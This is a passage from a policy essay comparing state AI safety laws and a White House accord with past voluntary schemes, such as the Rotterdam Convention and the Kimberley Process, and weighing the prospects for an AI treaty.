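California's law has no systematic way to verify what companies report. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to satisfy opponents. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million for breaching the EU's AI Act, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

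Illinois restored the audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether senior staff have the power to carry out the safety work. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The White House accord, signed less than three months later, leaves all of these points open, but its task force could adopt the Illinois wording almost unchanged.

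The six companies cannot use the accord as a substitute for the Illinois law. The state will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if the federal measure requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports. The accord meets neither requirement. If Congress wrote the accord's four steps into a statute that overrode state laws, companies would probably have fewer duties than they have now.

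Anthropic backed California's bill, while several technology trade associations opposed it or demanded changes. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Companies that already publish frameworks have little to lose from a law that makes their rivals do the same, much as DuPont had little to lose from regulation of CFCs. This may explain why the laws copied companies' existing practices and omitted requirements they feared.

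### Chemicals and diamonds

A voluntary scheme for dangerous chemicals is the clearest case of a pledge that became a treaty. In 1989 the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the UN Environment Programme began a procedure called prior informed consent. When enough was known about the dangers of a pesticide or industrial chemical, they sent the information to participating governments. Each government stated whether it would accept imports, and exporting countries were supposed to make their companies comply.

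At the Rio summit in 1992, governments aimed for full participation in the voluntary procedure by 2000, possibly through a binding text. They negotiated from 1996 to 1998 and adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. By then roughly 150 countries had appointed officials to run the voluntary procedure, so the negotiators were putting a working system into law. The voluntary procedure stayed in use until the treaty came into force in 2004.

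Chemical companies are not parties to the convention, so exporting states have to make them comply. The duty is modest, because listing a chemical does not ban it. Even so, adding one to the list requires consensus, and a few countries have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos since 2006. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

Governments put the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, into national law without a treaty. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners had agreed on a scheme to stop rebel armies from selling rough diamonds to pay for wars. Each participating government passes its own law requiring a certificate for every shipment and bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. That ban might have broken World Trade Organization rules, so the organization's members granted a waiver in 2003 and have renewed it since.

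A diamond-producing country that stays out loses most of its customers, so the scheme has more power over producers than EITI has over a country like Azerbaijan. National laws made the scheme's narrow promise enforceable, but the participants, who work by consensus, have never widened the definition of a "conflict diamond" beyond diamonds that finance rebels. Diamonds from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where soldiers killed miners in 2008, fell outside that definition. Global Witness, one of the groups that had campaigned for the scheme, left in 2011.

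### Private security and cyberattacks

Talks on private security have gone on much longer and produced less. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to consider binding rules for private military and security companies. The United States, Britain and other Western governments, which hired and hosted many of the largest companies, opposed the group. They preferred the Montreux Document and had little reason to accept stricter rules. In 2017 the Council gave the group a new mandate to draft a framework, but left open whether it would be binding.

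The UN's norms for how states behave in cyberspace are still voluntary. Experts from 20 governments agreed on 11 of these norms in 2015, including one against attacking critical infrastructure. Russia has long wanted a treaty on state conduct, while Western governments argue that existing international law already applies and fear that a treaty would help states control what people read. After another decade of talks, governments agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum, but no treaty is close.

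The Pall Mall Process, the British and French project on commercial hacking tools, progressed faster because its subject was narrower. Companies and researchers took part, and in April 2025 the two governments published a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported. It covers areas such as export controls and how governments buy and use the tools. The code is voluntary, but a government that follows it will have to change its licensing or purchasing rules, which bind companies. Israel, where the maker of Pegasus is based, was not among the first supporters.

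### When hardening works

In the two cases where a pledge became law or a treaty, officials could stop the product at a border. A customs officer can ask for a diamond certificate or check a drum of pesticide against a list, but no one can make a similar border check on a mercenary's conduct in another country or on malicious code.

The attitude of the companies' home countries mattered at least as much. Major exporters accepted the chemicals procedure, and the main diamond traders joined Kimberley. The home countries of the security companies resisted, and the countries with the strongest hacking abilities disagree about what a treaty should contain.

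A pledge is also easier to make binding when governments have already tried out the duty. The chemicals negotiators knew how many staff a country needed to answer import notices because countries had been answering them for years. A promise to "cooperate" on cyberattacks provides no such experience. The binding rule was also narrow in both successes: governments agreed to exchange notices or certificates, and largely left disputes about which chemicals or regimes were acceptable out of the text.

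These lessons come from four cases, which also differ in money, politics and timing. I think the home governments matter most, because a border check is useless if the exporting country won't cooperate.

### Stepping stone or delay

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, makes the best-known case for starting with a non-binding text. Such texts are easier to negotiate, and states can learn what keeping a promise involves before they bind themselves. Some then move to a treaty. Abbott and Snidal did not think this move was inevitable, or always desirable, because a non-binding text may suit a subject better. At Seoul, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the countries' plans as a first step towards global standards.

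The opposing argument is that even a modest pledge reduces the pressure for binding rules, and the experiments on regulatory preemption support this view. In private security, the Montreux Document gave reluctant governments an alternative to cite. Prović notes that Britain, which announced the Seoul commitments, has delayed its own frontier AI bill. In December 2026 Business Quarter reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted international principles to come before a British law.

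A pledge can lead to a law or take the place of one, and the politics around it probably decide which effect is stronger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the state can enforce. California legislators wanted a law anyway, and they could draw on company frameworks for language that the industry found hard to oppose. But this meant the law required little more than companies had already committed to in those frameworks. The British government had no bill ready, so it announced the pledge instead.

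Organisers can make legislation more likely by putting a deadline in the pledge. The Seoul text could have committed the two host governments to introduce legislation if fewer than 16 frameworks had appeared by February 2025. The governments could not have bound their parliaments, but they would have broken their own promise if they had then failed to introduce a bill.

### Prospects for an AI treaty

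The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty did not come out of the company pledges, and it would not require Mistral to publish a framework. Each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or to deal with those companies through other measures.

The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, looks unlikely to support anything stronger than a pledge. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The American delegation repeated the point in New Delhi five months later. A treaty could go ahead without the United States, as the Rotterdam Convention did, but American companies have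 a much larger share of frontier AI than they had of the chemicals trade.

China is more supportive of international rules, at least in public. It has called for a central UN role and in July 2025 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. None of this shows that China would let foreigners inspect its laboratories, and China's three Seoul signatories had not published their frameworks by the end of 2025.

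Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it. Even if both accept it, the compact would be another non-binding text.

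The Kimberley model may suit the United States better than a treaty. American officials object to international control, but the White House has asked companies to hire external auditors, and three states already have laws on frontier AI. Governments could agree on a minimum standard and each apply it at home, without international inspectors. However, AI has no full equivalent of the border checks that Kimberley uses for diamonds. A government can refuse to let a company sell access to an uncertified model, much as the EU can already order a model off its market, but it cannot stop people from copying one whose weights are already online. A refusal that discriminated against foreign companies might also need a WTO waiver.

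Incident reporting would be the best duty to try first. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical terms, and the EU code has its own reporting rules. Governments could agree on one form and voluntarily send each other the reports, with trade secrets removed, as they once did with notices about pesticides. After a few years they would know how many reports arrive, how often companies leave something out and which governments share reports as promised. A treaty limited to that exchange would require much less of the United States and China than a treaty on when to stop training a model.
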